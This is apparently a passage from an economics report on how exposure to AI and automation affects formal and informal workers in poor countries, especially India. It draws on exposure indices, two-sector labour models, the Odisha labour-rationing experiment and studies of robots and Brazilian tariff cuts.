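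The same task can also be harder to automate in one country than in another. Checking a land title, for example, is easier to automate where the registry is complete than where the job depends on knowing people in the local office. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge, for 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries, whether current technology could affordably take over a meaningful part of the work. The measure covers ordinary software and machinery as well as AI. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the judgements were of tasks that are exposed by American standards but not under local conditions, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

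A language model's scores for poor countries might just reproduce common assumptions about them, so Garg and colleagues tested the scores against surveys of which technologies firms use. The country-specific scores predicted technology use better than fixed scores did in 11 of 12 countries, which suggests they contain some real information. However, the task list is still American, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it can't capture everything people do, especially in informal or locally organised work.

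There is fairly good evidence that standard scores overstate exposure in poor countries, but only weak evidence of how much. For India, the 25–43 million jobs are best read as the number AI could largely take over if Indian offices worked like the ones the index is based on. That assumption becomes more accurate as more Indian offices digitise.

### Why informal workers score lower

Most of the direct evidence on formality comes from Latin America. Ciaschi and colleagues matched household surveys from 14 countries with four exposure indices: the Felten index, the IMF's adjusted version of it, the ILO's 2023 index and GENOE, which relies on language models answering simulated surveys about how likely AI is to displace each occupation. The indices use different scales, so the figures in the table can be compared only within each row.

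| Index | Formal workers | Informal workers | Poorest fifth of households | Richest fifth of households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten | 6.03 | 5.78 | 5.69 | 6.10 |
| IMF adjusted | 4.53 | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.52 |
| ILO 2023 | 0.317 | 0.237 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| GENOE | 0.294 | 0.269 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Formal workers score higher than informal workers on all four indexes, whether the researchers define informality by legal status or by type of business. The gap equals about 20% of the distance between the lowest- and highest-scoring occupational groups on the Felten index, about 13% on the ILO index, and only about 5% on the other two.

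Azuara, Ripani and Torres (2024) used another method in Chile, Mexico and Peru. In *AI and the Increase of Productivity and Labor Inequality in Latin America*, they assessed whether language-model software would cut the time that each occupation's tasks take. About three-quarters of jobs had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 6–20% had at least 40%. Formal workers were again more exposed than informal workers, according to a summary in *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026).

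Ciaschi and colleagues gave everyone in an occupational group the same score, so the gap they found between formal and informal workers shows only that informal workers are in different occupations, with more of them farming, cleaning and building and fewer typing. Registered and unregistered clerks get the same score, so the comparison can't show whether informality itself protects anyone. Montes-Rojas and colleagues read too much into such results when they conclude that low exposure protects informal workers from displacement but also keeps them from productivity gains.

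Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. Garg and colleagues found that countries with more informal work have a smaller share of exposed tasks, but that technology would more often replace labour in those tasks. After they adjusted for income per person, more informality was associated with less replacement. The original pattern may reflect poverty more than informality.

Some scores for typical informal jobs are also hard to believe. On GENOE, street sellers and similar workers score 0.41, the same as other sales workers and more than business and administration professionals, who score 0.33. On the ILO index, the street sellers score 0.22 and the professionals 0.48. A vegetable seller could therefore look more or less at risk than an accountant, depending on the index. GENOE is based on the American occupational classification, which puts street vendors in the same category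 as door-to-door sales workers, and this may explain part of the difference.

The indices agree more closely on education, and all four rise until about 13 years of schooling, around the end of secondary school. After that, the Felten and ILO scores keep rising, while the other two fall because they make some allowance for AI helping skilled workers or for obstacles to replacing them. Gmyrek and colleagues found that 32.5% of college graduates in low-income countries are in exposed jobs, not far below the 37.7% in high-income countries. Much of the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries therefore comes from poor countries having fewer graduates.

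Exposed workers in poor countries also tend to live in better-off households. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. These income figures cover 16 countries in Latin America and West Africa, so they aren't direct evidence about India, but they are consistent with the IMF's finding that exposure in India rises with earnings. The first people AI affects directly will mostly be well off by local standards.

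### Losses of income that leave the score unchanged

Exposure scores don't measure whether replacing a worker would save money. Ciaschi and colleagues point out that firms may delay adopting a technology where the labour it replaces is cheap. Murugan and colleagues put the average white-collar wage at $1,740 a month in India and $7,778 in the United States, after adjusting for local prices. An AI subscription that saves money for an American firm might not do so for an Indian one, at least until its price falls.

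The scores also don't measure pay. Suppose a woman types up handwritten forms at home for ₹10 a page and finishes 40 pages a day. Her contractor then starts sending her pages that software has already transcribed, and pays her ₹4 to check each one. She now finishes 70 pages a day, so her output has risen by 75%, but her daily income has fallen from ₹400 to ₹280. An economist who measured only her productivity would call this augmentation. Neither her exposure score nor her employment status has changed.

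A worker's hours can also fall without changing the score. Gmyrek and colleagues count many vehicle drivers among the workers AI could assist, and a driver who gets fewer trips keeps the same score because the tasks are the same.

Exposure indexes are even less able to measure the loss of customers. The vegetable seller's score is based only on her own work, although her income depends on what her customers earn. Murugan and colleagues have tried to account for one such link, the money that migrants send home. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but remittances from Russia equal 37% of its GDP, and Russian workers are highly exposed. Counting that dependence puts Tajikistan above the average. The same reasoning could apply within a country to people who make their living from an office district. White-collar workers hold about 14% of India's jobs and earn 30.4% of its wages, so their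 spending probably supports many workers whose own scores are low.

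## How does the loss of a formal job affect informal workers?

An office clerk who loses a formal job can lower informal workers' earnings in two ways. He stops buying lunch from the cart outside, and if he can't afford to wait for another office job, he may set up a cart of his own. Economists study both effects with two-sector models, which treat a poor country's economy as two kinds of work that people move between.

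### Two sectors and the people who move between them

The idea goes back to *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (Lewis, 1954), which divided developing economies into a modern sector and a traditional one. Economists often equate the traditional sector with subsistence farming. Lewis argued that this sector had more workers than it needed, so modern firms could keep hiring from it without raising wages. If ten relatives share farm work that eight could do, two can leave for a factory and the harvest will be the same size. By the same reasoning, if the factory closes and the two come home, the harvest doesn't grow, and each of the eight who stayed gets a fifth less.

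In 1970, Harris and Todaro, in *Migration, Unemployment and Development*, tried to explain why people in much of tropical Africa kept moving to cities that already had high unemployment. They assumed that politics kept the city wage well above farm earnings. People then move until

farm earnings = city wage × chance of getting a city job

Suppose a farm worker earns ₹12,000 a month and a city job pays ₹24,000. People keep moving to the city until the chance of getting a job falls to one in two, when the expected city wage equals the farm wage. A city with 100 jobs therefore attracts 200 people and leaves 100 without work. Lucas (2004), in *Life Earnings and Rural-Urban Migration*, compares this to a lottery in which the winners get a high-wage job and the losers are unemployed.

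In Lewis's theory, a dismissed clerk ends up sharing the work of people who already have too little of it, while in Harris and Todaro's he may stay in the city and wait for another formal job. In India, unemployment is high among young people in cities and very low among older men in villages, which suggests that both happen.

### What happens when AI becomes 1% cheaper

Montes-Rojas and colleagues added AI to a two-sector model and set its values to match a typical Latin American economy where half the workforce is informal. Formal firms use machinery, formal workers and AI that they import. Informal producers use only labour, and they sell only within the country. The formal firms combine AI and labour according to this equation:

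Z = [0.1 × M^ρ + 0.9 × F^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

M is the amount of AI, F is formal labour and Z is the two combined. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative prices change. A firm that wants the lowest costs will choose

M ÷ F = [(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (wage ÷ AI price)]^σ

If AI becomes 1% cheaper and wages stay the same, AI per formal worker rises by about 1.5% when σ is 1.5 and by 0.8% when σ is 0.8. The firm's spending on AI relative to its wage bill therefore rises by about 0.5% in the first case and falls by about 0.2% in the second.

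The number of jobs also depends on how much the firm sells. Suppose an invoicing company uses AI to cut the staff it needs per thousand invoices by 10%, and then lowers its prices. It will employ 4.6% fewer people if the lower prices bring in 6% more business, but 3.5% more people if they bring in 15% more business.

Informal work follows simpler rules, in which N is the number of informal workers and A is their productivity:

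informal output = A × N^0.65

informal pay = price × 0.65 × A × N^(−0.35)

The exponent of 0.65 means that returns diminish, so 10% more informal workers produce only 6.4% more, because they share the same few tools and pitches. People in the model move freely between the sectors, which keeps formal and informal pay equal. When formal firms want fewer workers, people move into informal work until pay is equal again.

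Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulated a 1% fall in the price of AI at both elasticities. At an elasticity of 1.5, formal firms replace some staff with AI, and those workers move into informal work. At 0.8, AI makes each formal worker more valuable, so formal firms hire more people. The table gives the sum of the quarterly changes over five years, in thousandths of the model's units.

| Outcome | Elasticity of 1.5 | Elasticity of 0.8 |
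|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Wages | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

These effects are tiny. If the units are proportions, the formal job loss at 1.5 averages about five jobs per million. Informal employment grows by at least five times as much as formal employment shrinks, so displaced workers can account for only a small part of the growth. Most of it comes from people choosing to work more because pay has risen. Informal work also grows faster than formal work at 0.8, so the informal share of employment rises slightly even in the case Montes-Rojas and colleagues treat as the favourable one.

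### Why wages can rise while formal jobs shrink

Cheaper AI lowers formal firms' costs, so they produce more and the country's income rises. People spend part of the extra income on informal goods and services, such as haircuts and cooked food, which raises the prices informal workers can charge. Informal pay is price multiplied by what an extra worker produces. Workers who lose formal jobs crowd into informal work and reduce what an extra worker produces there, but in the simulation prices rise enough that informal pay still increases. The country also spends less on AI imports and reduces its foreign debt, which lowers interest rates. Firms then buy more machinery, which makes their remaining workers more productive.

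The model measures wages in formal goods, which overstates the wage gain. An informal worker's pay buys more phone credit but slightly less street food, because street food prices have risen more than pay.

These indirect effects also raise the elasticity above which AI destroys formal jobs, from 1 in a simple model with one firm to about 1.35 in the full simulation. Montes-Rojas and colleagues explore a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6, so in their model AI may or may not destroy formal jobs. They have no direct estimate for AI in Latin America and infer the range from exposure scores, which are weak evidence because they don't measure how firms respond to prices. The elasticity probably also varies by occupation, with a higher value for invoice clerks than for teachers.

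Knowing the elasticity (σ) wouldn't be enough to predict the result, because the result also depends on what customers buy. If people buy formal and informal goods together, as they do scooters and roadside repairs, higher scooter sales raise demand for mechanics so much that wages rise and formal firms hire fewer people. In this case, formal employment falls at first even when σ is 0.8. If customers readily switch between the two, as they might between packaged and street snacks, formal employment doesn't fall until σ reaches about 1.88.

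Firms may also adopt more AI without any fall in its price, perhaps because managers think they ought to. Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulate this by raising the weight on AI in the firm's equation. Formal jobs and wages fall, and customers spend less. Informal employment therefore falls too, instead of absorbing the displaced workers. This happens at both elasticities, though less severely at 0.8. For a vegetable seller outside a shrinking office, this result may be closer to experience than the one in which her prices rise.

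### How much newcomers cost the people already there

The pay equation gives a rough idea of what informal workers lose when others join them and the benefits of cheaper AI don't reach them. If prices stay fixed,

new pay ÷ old pay = (new number of informal workers ÷ old number)^(−0.35)

In a hypothetical country with 1,000 workers, 100 have formal jobs. If a tenth of those jobs disappear and the ten people who held them take up informal work, the number of informal workers rises from 900 to 910 and informal workers' earnings fall by about 0.4%. If 500 of the 1,000 workers were formal, the same proportional loss would move 50 people into informal work, the number of informal workers would rise from 500 to 550, and their earnings would fall by about 3.3%.

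India resembles the first country, because only about 11% of its workers have protected salaried jobs. So many Indians already work informally that each newcomer makes little difference to the average. But newcomers don't spread evenly over the country. Farming and related work employ nearly half of India's informal workers, and a dismissed clerk can't easily take up such work unless his family has land. He is more likely to look for work near home that costs little to start, such as delivery riding or selling food.

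Assuming fixed prices is also optimistic, since food will probably get cheaper on a street with more food carts. A harsher assumption is that customers spend a fixed total, which more sellers have to share. The model's demand equation implies nearly this if spending on formal goods stays the same. The table applies both assumptions. The city and the trade are both in the country where 10% of workers are formal, and each is assumed to take in all ten displaced people.

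| Where the displaced workers go | Informal workers before and after | Fall in earnings, fixed prices | Fall in earnings, fixed total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All informal work, 10% of workers formal | 900 → 910 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| All informal work, half of workers formal | 500 → 550 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| One city | 150 → 160 | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| One trade | 50 → 60 | 6.2% | 16.7% |

Delivery riding is close to the last column. If the number of riders grows by a fifth and orders stay the same, the average rider's income falls by a sixth.

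When people who lose formal jobs crowd into one place or trade, they concentrate the loss on fewer informal workers more than they increase the total. If prices are fixed, each newcomer reduces the existing workers' combined earnings by about a third of one informal income, whether 50 or 900 people share the loss. If customers' total spending is fixed, the loss is close to one full income, although customers gain part of that through lower prices. If India lost a tenth of its protected salaried jobs, or about 7 million, and everyone who lost one moved into informal work, existing informal workers would together lose the equivalent of roughly 2.5 million to 7 million informal incomes.

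### Unequal pay and waiting for work

In the 2026 model, a worker who moves from a formal job to an informal one loses no income, because the two pay the same. This is unrealistic for India, where, according to the official survey, average self-employed earnings are 26% lower than average salaried earnings for men and 65% lower for women. Differences in education and working hours explain part of these gaps, so a particular clerk might lose less. Even so, the model leaves out the dismissed worker's own loss, which is probably the largest single one.

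The model also has no unemployment. *The Harris-Todaro Hypothesis* (Khan, 2007) explains that Harris and Todaro introduced unemployment by assuming that expected wages are equal, rather than wages themselves. This changes the number of people in informal work. In the earlier example, 200 people were in a city with 100 jobs. If AI eliminates ten of those jobs, 110 people are out of work and the chance of having a job falls to 45%. At farm earnings of ₹12,000, people leave the city until the chance is back to 50%, with 180 people for 90 jobs.

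The loss of ten formal jobs has therefore sent 20 people back to farm work, because each job had also kept one unemployed applicant in the city. Unemployment has fallen from 100 people to 90, so an official who looked only at that number would think the labour market had improved. Fewer people would return if their arrival lowered farm earnings, since a long wait in the city would then look more attractive.

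### Who spends the gains from AI

The 2026 model has a single household that supplies all the labour, owns all the firms and does all the shopping. When a firm replaces a worker, the household loses a wage and gains a profit, and it spends profits the same way it spends wages. The rise in informal prices depends heavily on this assumption.

Replacing formal workers with AI can reduce informal sellers' takings even when it raises the country's income. Suppose an employer replaces 100 clerks, who each earn ₹24,000 a month, with imported AI that costs ₹9,000 a month per clerk. The owners gain ₹1.5 million a month. The clerks find informal work at ₹14,000 a month, so together they lose ₹1 million, and the country's income rises by ₹500,000. If clerks spend 30% of their income with informal sellers and owners spend 5%, the sellers lose ₹300,000 in sales to clerks and gain ₹75,000 from owners,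 so their takings fall by ₹225,000 a month. A model with only one household would show their takings rising, because it would apply the same spending share to all income.

These shares are invented, and the result could reverse if the owners hired more drivers and cooks. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't show who gains and who loses, and they propose modelling formal and informal households separately as the next step. Their breakdown of welfare by source of income is hard to use because it shows a negative contribution from informal labour income at an elasticity of 0.8, although informal employment and wages both rise in their main results.

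### A 1% fall in price and a thirteenfold one

The simulated fall in the AI price is small and temporary. The price starts 1% below normal and drifts back, to 0.66% below after a year and 0.12% below after five. Real prices have fallen much faster and have kept falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of five- to tenfold a year, which is still far faster than anything the model simulates.

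Multiplying the simulated effects by a large number wouldn't correct for this, because Montes-Rojas and colleagues solve their model with an approximation that works only near its starting point. The choice of elasticity (σ) matters far more when prices change a lot. Suppose AI starts at 10% of what a firm spends on AI and staff together, and wages don't change. If the price of AI falls to a thirteenth of its starting level, the AI share in the firm's equation rises to 29% if σ is 1.5 and falls to 6% if σ is 0.8. After a second fall of the same proportion, the shares are 59% and 4%.

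Few firms would adjust that quickly. Replacing a clerk also costs more than having AI answer test questions, since someone has to connect the software to the accounts and check its work. As Roodman and Bye point out, benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The price an Indian employer pays has probably fallen by less than 13-fold a year, but by much more than 1%. The model is therefore useful for showing how the effects reach informal workers, but of little use for predicting their size.

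### Hidden underemployment in Odisha

When people who lose formal jobs move into informal work, the harm to existing informal workers depends on whether those workers already have enough to do. Asking them is unreliable because a man who sells firewood for want of a better job will usually tell an interviewer that he is working. In *Labor Rationing*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021) instead tested whether workers had enough to do by hiring men away from their villages and observing what happened to those who stayed.

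Researchers ran an experiment in 60 villages in the eastern Indian state of Odisha between 2014 and 2018. Men could sign up for two to four weeks of manufacturing work outside their village. In 30 villages, chosen at random within matched pairs, the researchers hired an average of 24% of the men in the casual labour force. In the other 30, they hired between one and five men. They then surveyed the men who had signed up but weren't hired, and a sample of other villagers.

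The test for a surplus of workers is whether the wage or the number of jobs changes when some workers leave. Suppose ten men want work at the going wage and there are five jobs. If four of the men leave, the remaining six can still fill all five jobs, so a larger share of them find work while the wage and the number of jobs stay the same. Without a surplus, employers would have to pay more or hire fewer people.

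In the slack months of the farming year, the villages appeared to have a large surplus of labour. Removing a quarter of the men had no detectable effect on wages or on the total number of local jobs. For the men who had signed up but stayed behind, the share of days with paid work was 5.4 percentage points higher than the 14.5% in the other villages, an increase of 38%. In busier months, removing the men raised wages by 5% and reduced local paid employment by 22%, so labour was scarce for at least part of the year.

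Much of the surplus had been hidden in self-employment. When paid jobs opened up in the slack months, self-employment among the men who had stayed fell by 24%. Breza and colleagues conclude that at least that share of self-employment existed only because the men couldn't find wage work, though the estimate is imprecise. Among all villagers with small landholdings, the figure for work on their own farms was 64%. Unemployment, as measured by the usual survey question, did not change significantly. The researchers also asked whether a man would have taken a job at the going wage instead of what he did that day. On this measure, unmet demand for work fell by 7 percentage points.

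The experiment hired men out of their villages, whereas the loss of formal jobs pushes people into them, so the end of the experiment gives some indication of the effect. Two weeks after the slack-season jobs finished and the hired men came home, those who had stayed no longer had extra work, because the returning men had taken back their share of a fixed amount of work. Wages were no different from those in the other villages.

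If slack-season labour works this way, the 2026 model understates how much newcomers reduce earnings. Suppose 100 labourers share 15 jobs a day and ten more arrive. Each labourer's chance of a day's work drops from 15% to 13.6%, so his expected earnings fall by 9%. The model's equation with fixed prices gives a fall of 3.3% for the same inflow, because in the model the newcomers add to output. In an Odisha village in a slack month, they would add almost nothing to paid work, as Lewis supposed. Those who couldn't find labouring work that day would turn to self-employment, where they would compete with others who turned to it for the same reason.

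The experiment covered men in one state, for a few weeks at a time, and results from village labour markets may not hold in a city like Bengaluru. Employers might also lower wages and hire more people if the newcomers stayed for years. The evidence applies most directly to migrants who lose city jobs and go home. The time of year would matter a great deal for them, because a man who returns just before the harvest may find work that needs doing, but in a slack month he mostly takes days of work from his neighbours.

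## What happened when robots and trade shocks destroyed formal jobs?

The two-sector model predicts that some people who lose formal jobs will move into informal work, but it is poor at predicting how many will move or how long they will stay. The closest precedents are industrial robots and cuts in import tariffs, and most of the detailed studies cover Latin America. In the Brazilian regions hit hardest by tariff cuts, more people were out of work after five years, and more were in informal work after fifteen. The robot studies mostly find fewer formal jobs or lower formal pay, but they show less about where the workers went.

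### How economists compare places

Nobody can observe Brazil without robots, so economists compare places within a country. Car makers buy many robots and clothing factories buy few, so a district where many people made cars before the robots arrived is more exposed than one where people sewed shirts. Brambilla, César and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of robots in Latin America*, measure this by adding up, over all industries:

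exposure = industry's initial share of the district's workers × robots per thousand workers in that industry nationally

Suppose car makers add eight robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. Exposure rises by 0.8 in a district where 10% of workers make cars, and by 0.08 in one where 1% do. Economists then check whether, for example, unemployment rose more in the first district than in the second.

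A car plant might buy robots and hire workers because its sales are growing, which would make robots appear to create jobs. To avoid this problem, Brambilla and colleagues used only the part of robot adoption they could predict from adoption in the same industries in 22 European countries. Europe was ahead of Latin America, so its purchases mostly reflect better and cheaper robots, not conditions in a particular Argentine city. They also found that districts that later got more robots had followed similar trends to other districts between 1998 and 2004.

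The comparison measures only relative effects. If unemployment falls from 10% to 9% in the car district and from 10% to 7% in the other, the estimated effect of robots is a two-point rise in unemployment, although it fell in both places. Something like this happened in Latin America, where most districts improved between 2004 and 2016 and the more exposed ones improved less. The comparison also leaves out any effect that robots have on the whole country, such as cheaper cars.

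A country can therefore gain from trade overall even if some of its regions lose heavily. In *Trade and Informality in the Presence of Labor Market Frictions and Regulations*, Dix-Carneiro, Goldberg and colleagues modeled a whole economy and found that a large informal sector increases a country's gains from trade.

### Robots in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico

Between 2004 and 2016, the number of industrial robots rose from almost none to about 2,000 in Argentina, from about 200 to about 10,000 in Brazil, and from about 2,500 to about 20,000 in Mexico. Brambilla and colleagues combined these counts with household surveys from 91 districts. They found that a typical year's increase in exposure to robots, 0.027 per thousand workers, raised unemployment by 0.10 percentage points and the informal share of employees by 0.23 points, relative to districts with no increase.

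The number of formal salaried jobs fell. Robots are expensive, so large firms buy most of them, and large firms hire more of their staff formally because inspectors are more likely to catch them if they don't.

A higher informal share doesn't prove that the dismissed workers found informal jobs. If a district has 60 formal and 40 informal employees and five of the formal ones lose their jobs, the informal share rises from 40% to 42% without anyone taking informal work. In the actual data, the rise in unemployment looks too small to explain the whole increase in the informal share, so some people probably did move into informal jobs or self-employment. But when Brambilla and colleagues counted informal employees and self-employed people directly, the estimated increases were too imprecise to be sure of.

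The effects also look too big. An extra 0.10 percentage points of unemployment is one person per thousand in the labour force, or about 37 unemployed people per robot, while the best-known American estimate is six jobs lost per robot. Brambilla and colleagues advise caution about the size and suggest that firms buying robots were also buying software and outsourcing work. I trust the direction of their results much more than the size.

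Workers under 35 suffered most, while unemployment and informality hardly changed among those over 50. People with only primary education tended to become unemployed, while those with secondary education were more likely to end up in informal work. Brambilla and colleagues think informal work had less room to absorb the less educated group because 48% of them were already informal, compared with 28% of the more educated group. If they are right, informal work could be even less able to absorb displaced workers in India. Pay also fell for formal employees aged 36–49 and informal employees aged 50–65, but self-employed people's average income showed no clear change.

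### Places where robots came with more jobs

Results from Asia are more positive overall. The World Bank's *New Technologies Have Boosted Employment in East Asia and Pacific* (2025) reports that robots displaced about 1.4 million low-skilled workers between 2018 and 2022, while 2 million new jobs appeared for skilled workers. Higher productivity let firms expand, which largely offset the displacement.

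The total doesn't show that work shifted from some people to others. A 50-year-old machine operator who loses his job gains nothing from an opening for an engineer, and the World Bank found that robots pushed older and less skilled workers into informal jobs. This finding matches the Latin American evidence on education but not on age, since older workers there were fairly safe.

Results vary among rich countries too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a study in which each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but service jobs grew enough to keep total local employment steady. In another study, by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, cheaper robots increased employment in the industries that bought them because output grew enough to require more workers. Whether employment grows this way depends on how much more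 customers at home and abroad will buy. An Asian exporter with a growing foreign market can add both robots and workers, while a Brazilian factory selling mainly at home may have less room to grow.

### Robots in America, lost work in Mexico and Colombia

A worker can lose a job to a robot in another country. American firms used to send parts to Mexico for assembly and import the finished goods. If a robot in Ohio can do the assembly, the Mexican plant loses orders.

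In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) studied how American robots affected employment in 1,805 local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. A place counted as exposed if many people there made exports in industries where American firms were both adding robots and relying on imports from Mexico. In a place with average exposure, the share of working-age people with a job grew by 0.43 percentage points less over the 25 years than it would have without exposure. That is about 270,000 fewer jobs nationally, assuming robots had little effect on employment through lower prices elsewhere.

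The whole effect came after 2000, when American firms were installing robots faster. It was strongest among machine operators and people with only primary schooling. Some displaced workers seem to have found jobs in crafts, shops and other services. Faber broke the losses down by gender, education, occupation and industry, but not by formality, so his results don't show how many people ended up in informal work.

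Some people may have moved away instead. In Faber's main estimates, the fall in the working-age population was about three-quarters as large as the fall in employment, although the population result did not hold in his most demanding test. Such migration makes the damage look smaller because people who leave no longer count as jobless in the place they left.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, used Mexican data for 2004–2014 to study the effects of robots in the United States. They found that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered growth in Mexico's exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%, but they found no effect on overall wage employment in Mexico.

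Colombia is a cleaner test because it had only 124 robots of its own in 2016. In *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020) used social security records covering about nine million workers each quarter from 2011 to 2016. They estimated that American robots eliminated 63,000 to 100,000 formal jobs in Colombia, roughly one for each robot. Dismissals rose and wages fell, with larger losses in places that had exported more to the United States.

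The damage was smaller where informal work was more common. Kugler and colleagues suggest that workers there could take a second, informal job, or that cheap informal suppliers kept formal firms competitive. Both are possible, but neither explains what happened to the people who were dismissed. Once someone stops paying contributions, the records don't show whether she is unemployed, selling food or looking after her children.

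Newer work by three of the same researchers makes the Colombian job losses less certain. In *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025) followed 2.9 million workers from 2009 to 2016. Those in highly exposed industries earned about 1.4% less in total than those in less exposed ones, but they had formal earnings in just as many years. They also left or lost their jobs less often, whereas the earlier study found more dismissals. The earlier study found the biggest losses in small and medium-sized firms, but the later one found the biggest pay losses in large firms.

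The two studies sampled different people. The later one includes only workers who already had formal earnings in 2009, so it can miss young people who never got a formal job. That could explain part of the difference in results, though probably not the reversal on dismissals. Established workers seem to have lost mainly pay, with the largest losses among those who changed industry or moved to another area. Workers who found another employer in the same industry avoided a loss.

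### Brazil five and fifteen years after its tariff cuts

Brazil provides the best evidence on how long the damage lasts. Between 1990 and 1995, the government cut the average import tariff from 30.5% to 12.8%. Farming lost little protection, while tariffs on clothing and rubber fell by more than 30 percentage points. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, compared regions by how much protection their industries had lost. The figures below show how a region fared relative to one whose tariff cut was 10 percentage points smaller, which is close to the gap between a very exposed region and a barely exposed one.

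By 2000, the share of working-age people without work had risen 3.0 percentage points more in the harder-hit region than in the other. Informal employment had also risen more there, though by a somewhat smaller margin. By 2010, the difference in joblessness had disappeared, but informal employment had risen 5.3 points more in the harder-hit region. The early increase in informal employment was mainly among employees, and the later increase was mainly in self-employment.

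People probably spent years without work and then gave up on finding a formal job. The census can't prove this because it doesn't follow individuals, but Dix-Carneiro and Kovak got similar results when they tracked people born in the same years. Very few people seem to have moved to regions with more jobs.

Employment records follow individuals only while they are in formal work. Among people who had worked in industries open to foreign competition, those in the harder-hit region spent 9.9 fewer months in formal jobs between 1990 and 2010, compared with an average of 125 months. They lost formal earnings worth 1.8 years of their old pay, though informal earnings would have made up some of that.

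The gap kept growing for 15 years after the tariffs stopped falling. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak argue that this happened because firms let old machinery wear out and invested elsewhere, and each departure made the region less attractive to the firms that remained.

People in shops, construction and other work with no foreign competition also lost about 5.7 months of formal employment. Most of that loss came from having fewer chances to move into factory jobs, so it isn't clear evidence that they lost customers. The loss does show that help reserved for workers in the affected industries would miss many of the people a shock harms.

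Existing informal workers also lost income at first. Informal earnings in the harder-hit region fell by about 4.3% by 2000, relative to the other region. By 2010 the gap had mostly closed, even though more people were in informal work. This recovery is hard to explain if newcomers drag down pay, and it surprised Dix-Carneiro and Kovak. Former factory workers may have brought skills that raised average informal earnings, which would hide a continuing loss among those who had been informal workers all along.

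Other economists give trade a smaller role. *The Distributional Impacts of Trade*, a World Bank review, cites work by Bosch, Goñi and Maloney, who found that rising labour costs and less flexible rules did much more than trade to increase informality in Brazil between 1983 and 2002. Both results can be right, because labour costs and rules can explain most of the national increase while tariffs explain why informality rose more in some regions than in others. Bosch and his colleagues also looked only within manufacturing, so they missed people who left it.

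The reverse happened in Vietnam, where workers moved from informal to formal manufacturing when a trade deal with the United States increased exports.

### Where labour inspectors rarely came

Brazilian firms could respond to the tariff cuts by dismissing workers or by keeping them off the books. Ulyssea and Ponczek (2021), in *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and the Labor Market Effects of Trade*, tested whether strict enforcement changed that choice. Inspectors travel by car, so they are less likely to visit firms far from a labour office. The researchers therefore measured enforcement by driving distance to labour offices, counting only those that had opened before the tariffs fell.

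They also used the number of inspections per 100 firms, and used distance to help isolate the effect of enforcement. The table gives their estimates for a large tariff cut, in percentage points, between 1991 and 2000.

| Measure of enforcement | Workers covered | Rise in informality | Rise in people without work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from a labour office | All | 10 | About 0 |
| Near a labour office | All | 3 | 3.9 |
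| 0.9 inspections per 100 firms | Low-skilled | 12.1 | About 0 |
| 17.2 inspections per 100 firms | Low-skilled | About 0 | 10.3 |

The shock turned formal jobs into informal ones where enforcement was weak, and hardly anyone there ended up without work, but more people lost work altogether where enforcement was strict. More formal businesses also survived under weak enforcement, probably because they could cut costs by hiring informally.

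Labour offices aren't placed at random, and a remote town may differ from a city in many ways. Ulyssea and Ponczek therefore controlled for distance to the state capital, earlier informality, inequality and local public spending, and their results still held. The evidence is good for the first decade, but it stops in 2000, just when the more lasting effects were appearing.

### Does informal work soften the loss or make it permanent?

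The case for informal work as a cushion is strongest for people who would otherwise have no income. Cambodia had to rely on informal work when a border conflict sent nearly 940,000 migrants home from Thailand. More than 70% of job openings were in manufacturing, but only 4–5% of the returnees had relevant experience, according to *Cambodia’s 2026 Outlook Strains Under Multiple Shocks*, Cambodia Investment Review's account of a World Bank assessment. Many returnees went into farming, construction, small services and household businesses.

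That kept people working, but it was a poor substitute for a wage in Thailand. The same account describes more unpaid family work and higher household debt. World Bank simulations suggested that poverty among migrants' households could rise by 20 percentage points if there weren't enough jobs for the migrants.

Brazil's displaced workers never seem to have got their formal jobs back. Informal jobs usually offer less training, and factory employers may see someone who has run a stall for ten years as a poor candidate. Firms that have learned to manage without formal contracts may also see little reason to offer them again.

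But the Brazilian evidence doesn't show that informal work caused the loss to last. Formal jobs kept disappearing because investment went elsewhere, and a ban on street stalls wouldn't have brought that investment back. A test of the argument would need to compare formal employment in strictly and weakly policed regions 15 or 20 years after the shock.

Weak enforcement harmed some workers even in the short run. Ulyssea and Ponczek found that formal employment fell further where inspectors were scarce, so some people became informal who would have kept a formal job under stricter enforcement. This partly offset the benefit to workers who would otherwise have been dismissed. On balance, the evidence supports letting people take informal work after a shock, but not treating the resulting low unemployment as a recovery.

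### From factories to offices

According to *Jobs and Technology* (Arias 2025), the main difference between robots and generative AI is that robots displaced low-skilled workers in routine manual jobs, while generative AI is moving into the cognitive work of more skilled people. Educated people can more often afford to wait for another formal job, so a larger share of the workers displaced by AI may be unemployed at first than was the case with robots.

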